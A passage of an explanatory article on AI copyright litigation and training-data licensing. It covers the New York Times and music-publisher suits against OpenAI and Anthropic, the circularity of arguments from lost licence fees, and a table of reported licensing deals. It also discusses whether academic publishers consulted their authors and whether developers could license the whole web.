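- **Outputs.** The *Times* attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had exploited a bug. In October 2025, Stein also let the authors argue that ChatGPT's detailed summaries of their novels infringe copyright.
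- **Authorship information.** Some publishers say that OpenAI stripped out bylines and copyright notices. A separate federal statute forbids this if the person removing them has reason to know that it will enable or conceal infringement.

The authorship claim could matter to people the Anthropic settlement left out. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and most courts do not require the owner to have registered the work. But the plaintiff has to show what the developer knew, which is difficult if a routine filter deleted the byline because the line had no full stop.

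OpenAI has asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and his decision is pending. The US government has sided with OpenAI, but its view does not bind a judge. Ross had also cited a government statement, from the Justice Department, to the Third Circuit and still lost. Thomson Reuters denied that the statement supported a fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

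In an outside brief supporting neither party, Sag gives OpenAI most of what it wants. He argues that training is highly transformative and that its commercial motive is therefore almost irrelevant. He treats downloading pirated books as part of the market-harm question and not as a separate use, which is closer to Judge Chhabria's approach than to Judge Alsup's. He also argues that copyright is a poor remedy for the collective harm of market dilution because it gives rights to individuals.

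The Copyright Alliance denies that training has a transformative purpose and cites the Ross ruling in support. It also argues that even a transformative use can be unfair, that the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision has weakened the cases OpenAI relies on, and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against a developer. The two sides also disagree about licensing. The Copyright Alliance says that robust markets for training licences exist, whereas Sag says that owners have suffered no harm to any licensing market that the law protects.

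### Anthropic and song lyrics

Concord, Universal and another music publisher sued Anthropic in October 2023 for training Claude on the lyrics of at least 500 songs. They also complained that Claude recited lyrics to users, and they asked the court to restrict both practices while the case continued. In January 2025, Anthropic settled part of that request by agreeing to keep its safeguards against reciting lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee still had to decide whether to stop the company from training new models on the publishers' lyrics in the meantime.

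The judge refused the publishers' request in March 2025. They had argued that unlicensed training was damaging their chance to sell licences. She replied that they were asking her to define a market for training licences before anyone had decided whether developers needed to pay. The court heard the parties again in October 2026.

Lyrics make a useful test because publishers already license them to websites that display them. If Claude shows a user a song's lyrics, the publishers can point to customers who pay for that use, so they can argue they lost money without relying on a new theory about AI. They have no comparable history of charging people to analyse lyrics. The Munich court made a similar distinction between preparing data and storing lyrics in the GEMA case.

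### Why lost licence fees are a circular argument

Judge Lee had run into the circularity problem in the fourth fair use factor, market harm. Suppose a novelist says that a developer harmed her by training on her book without paying a $5,000 licence fee. Her argument goes as follows:

1. The developer's copying cost her $5,000.
2. It cost her that only if the developer had to pay.
3. The developer had to pay only if the copying was not fair use.
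4. The copying was not fair use because it cost her $5,000.

The fourth step assumes the third, and the same reasoning would count against a parodist or a book reviewer, who also saves a fee by quoting without permission. Chhabria rejected the claim to lost fees in the Meta case for this reason.

The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Stein, has tried to avoid this circular reasoning in two ways. In 1994, it ruled on a case about a scientist at the oil company Texaco who had photocopied eight journal articles for his files. The judges counted the publishers' lost fees only because they came from a market that was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Companies could already buy permission to photocopy through a central agency, so the publishers' loss was more than hypothetical.

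In 2006, the same court considered a history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced the band's concert posters at a small size. The posters' owner had wanted a fee and could show that others paid one. The judges held that this made no difference, because the book used the posters for a new purpose, and an owner cannot take over the market for transformative uses by offering to license them.

The two decisions are consistent if a judge first asks whether the use is transformative. Sag's position is that if it is, lost licence fees should not count. But then the first factor settles whether those fees count, and the fourth adds nothing on that question. Judges have also treated transformation as a matter of degree since *Warhol*, so a use may be somewhat transformative and still compete with licences the owner could sell.

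Rights holders have a good reply to the charge of circularity. If judges ignored every market that was still forming, a company could copy everything at once, leave nobody with a reason to buy licenses, and then point to the absence of buyers. In the Ross appeal, *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) argued that the analysis is not circular. The Phoenix Center (2025), a think tank, argued that copyright owners have a legitimate market in AI training.

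But licensing deals don't prove that developers owe anything, because a developer may pay to avoid a lawsuit it expects to win. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of losing $3,000 in damages over a book, a licence is worth up to $300 to it, even though it thinks training is probably lawful. Damages in one case therefore raise the price of licences, and plaintiffs in the next case can present the higher price as evidence of a market.

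The most informative deals would be those in which a developer could already get the text lawfully and paid only for permission to train. Since Alsup's ruling, a developer that trusts his reasoning can buy a second-hand book for a few dollars and scan it. If developers still paid thousands for books, that would suggest they doubt his ruling or want something else, such as clean files. A judge who doesn't know why they paid should give the price little weight.

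The Ross case is an odd one for proving lost licence fees. Thomson Reuters refused Ross's request for a licence because it wanted to keep its customers, not to collect a fee. When a developer uses someone's work to sell a substitute, as Ross did, judges can find harm without assuming any right to charge for training.

### What developers pay for

The Copyright Alliance cites several agreements as evidence of a market. The table includes four of these and three others, with prices from press reports.

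| Owner and developer | Date | What the developer gets | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and OpenAI | July 2023 | Part of the text archive, for training | Not disclosed |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | December 2023 | Articles for training and for summaries in ChatGPT | Not disclosed |
| Reddit and Google | February 2024 | A live feed of posts, which Google may train on | About $60 million a year |
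| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | Current and archived articles, for answers and to improve products | More than $250 million over five years |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | November 2024 | Selected non-fiction books, for training over three years | $5,000 per book |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon | May 2025 | Articles for training and for excerpts in Amazon's products | $20–25 million a year |
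| Getty Images and Perplexity | October 2025 | Images to display in search results | Not disclosed |

The deals differ too much to work out a going rate for training. News deals usually combine training with the right to show recent articles in answers, and developers may care more about the second because a model's training data doesn't include the latest news. The News Corp price also reportedly includes credits for using OpenAI's technology. The large record companies signed several separate agreements in late 2025 for models that make music, including two with Stability AI and one with a start-up called Klay.

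Reddit's agreement with Google is an example of an access licence. Users keep the copyright in their posts and give Reddit only a broad licence under its terms of service. Google is paying for a reliable feed, and the people who wrote the posts receive nothing. Wikipedia is a clearer example because anyone may reuse its articles free of charge under an open licence. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others pay the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, for fast and well-organised access, not for permission to copy. (The foundation has filed its own brief in the OpenAI litigation.) Sag is right that such deals do not establish a market for training rights, but the HarperCollins agreement is much better evidence of one.

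How a developer accessed its training data can also be grounds for a separate legal claim. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it had scraped their sites in breach of their terms and bypassed technical barriers. If they prove this, they may win on those claims even if a judge finds that the training was fair use.

### Whether publishers asked their authors

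A licence from a publisher shows that the publisher agreed, but not that the author did. This matters most in academic publishing, because scholars routinely sign over their copyright, or grant an exclusive licence, to get published. The publisher can then sell training rights without asking them.

In May 2024, Informa, the owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, told investors about a deal that gave Microsoft access to its content for an initial fee of $10 million. Many authors learned of it from the press and complained that nobody had consulted them. Wiley, another large academic publisher, expected to earn $44 million from two similar deals and confirmed that authors could not opt out. Both companies said they would pay royalties where authors' contracts provided for them. Scholars normally receive no royalties for journal articles, so that promise mostly benefits book authors.

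Other publishers gave their authors a choice. Cambridge University Press invited its authors to opt in. Johns Hopkins University Press told authors in 2025 that it would license their books unless they objected by a deadline, and that they could expect less than $100 a title. HarperCollins offered authors half of the $5,000 and included only the books of those who accepted. Trade publishers may have had less choice about whether to ask, since their contracts often leave such rights with the author. Meta ran into this difficulty when it tried to license books in 2023.

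Of these publishers, only Cambridge and HarperCollins obtained their authors' consent. Taylor & Francis and Wiley had the legal power to sell, but a historian who signed a contract in 1998 is unlikely to have anticipated chatbots. This also weakens the claim that licensing protects writers, because if judges decided that developers must pay, the money for much academic work would go to companies that had already sold such work without asking. Some scholars would not mind, since they wrote to be read and cited, but they had no opportunity to say so.

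### Whether developers could license the whole web

Finally, Sag argues that licensing is impossible at the scale of the internet. Developers have said the same for years, and President Trump agreed in July 2025, saying that paying for every article and book was "not doable".

This is correct for individually negotiated licences. Spending one minute finding the owner of each of the Olmo team's 9.7 billion web documents would take one person about 80,000 years of full-time work, before any bargaining. Many owners would be impossible to trace, and a site like the Cork newspaper's can license only part of what is on its pages.

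The price would also be prohibitive if developers paid for the whole web at the rate Microsoft paid for books. At $5,000 for a book of 100,000 tokens, each token costs five cents, and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would cost $500 billion. Most web pages are worth far less than a published book, but even at a hundredth of that rate the bill would be $5 billion. Most owners would then receive too little to cover the cost of sending the payment.

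Developers may still be able to license some works. At HarperCollins's price, a three-year licence for all 482,460 books on the Anthropic settlement list would cost about $2.4 billion, compared with the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid to settle. Some material has few owners to negotiate with, such as the lyrics at issue in the *Concord* case, which three music publishers control, and Westlaw, which one company owns. Judges apply fair use to particular works, so the difficulty of tracing obscure bloggers is not a reason for OpenAI to avoid paying the *Times*. Chhabria similarly wrote in the Meta case that if companies need protected works as much as they claim, they will find a way to pay for them.

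Collective licensing could cover some of the cases in between. A radio station pays a society such as GEMA, which distributes the money to its members, instead of negotiating with every songwriter. The system works because professional songwriters join and societies keep records of what they wrote. Nobody keeps such records for people who comment on news sites. A society also cannot license the work of people who never joined unless a statute lets it. India's proposal would allow this, but those people would lose their right to refuse.

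Developers can also leave out what they can't license. The experiments with Apertus and Comma suggest that developers can train a useful model without a good deal of the web, although nobody has shown this for the largest commercial models. Licensing is therefore impossible only if a developer chooses to train on nearly everything. That choice may still be defensible, because a general chatbot benefits from the breadth of the web and most page owners would never have sold a licence. But this defence is much stronger for copying billions of ordinary pages than for copying a book, an archive or a song catalogue whose owner can be reached and is willing to sell a licence.
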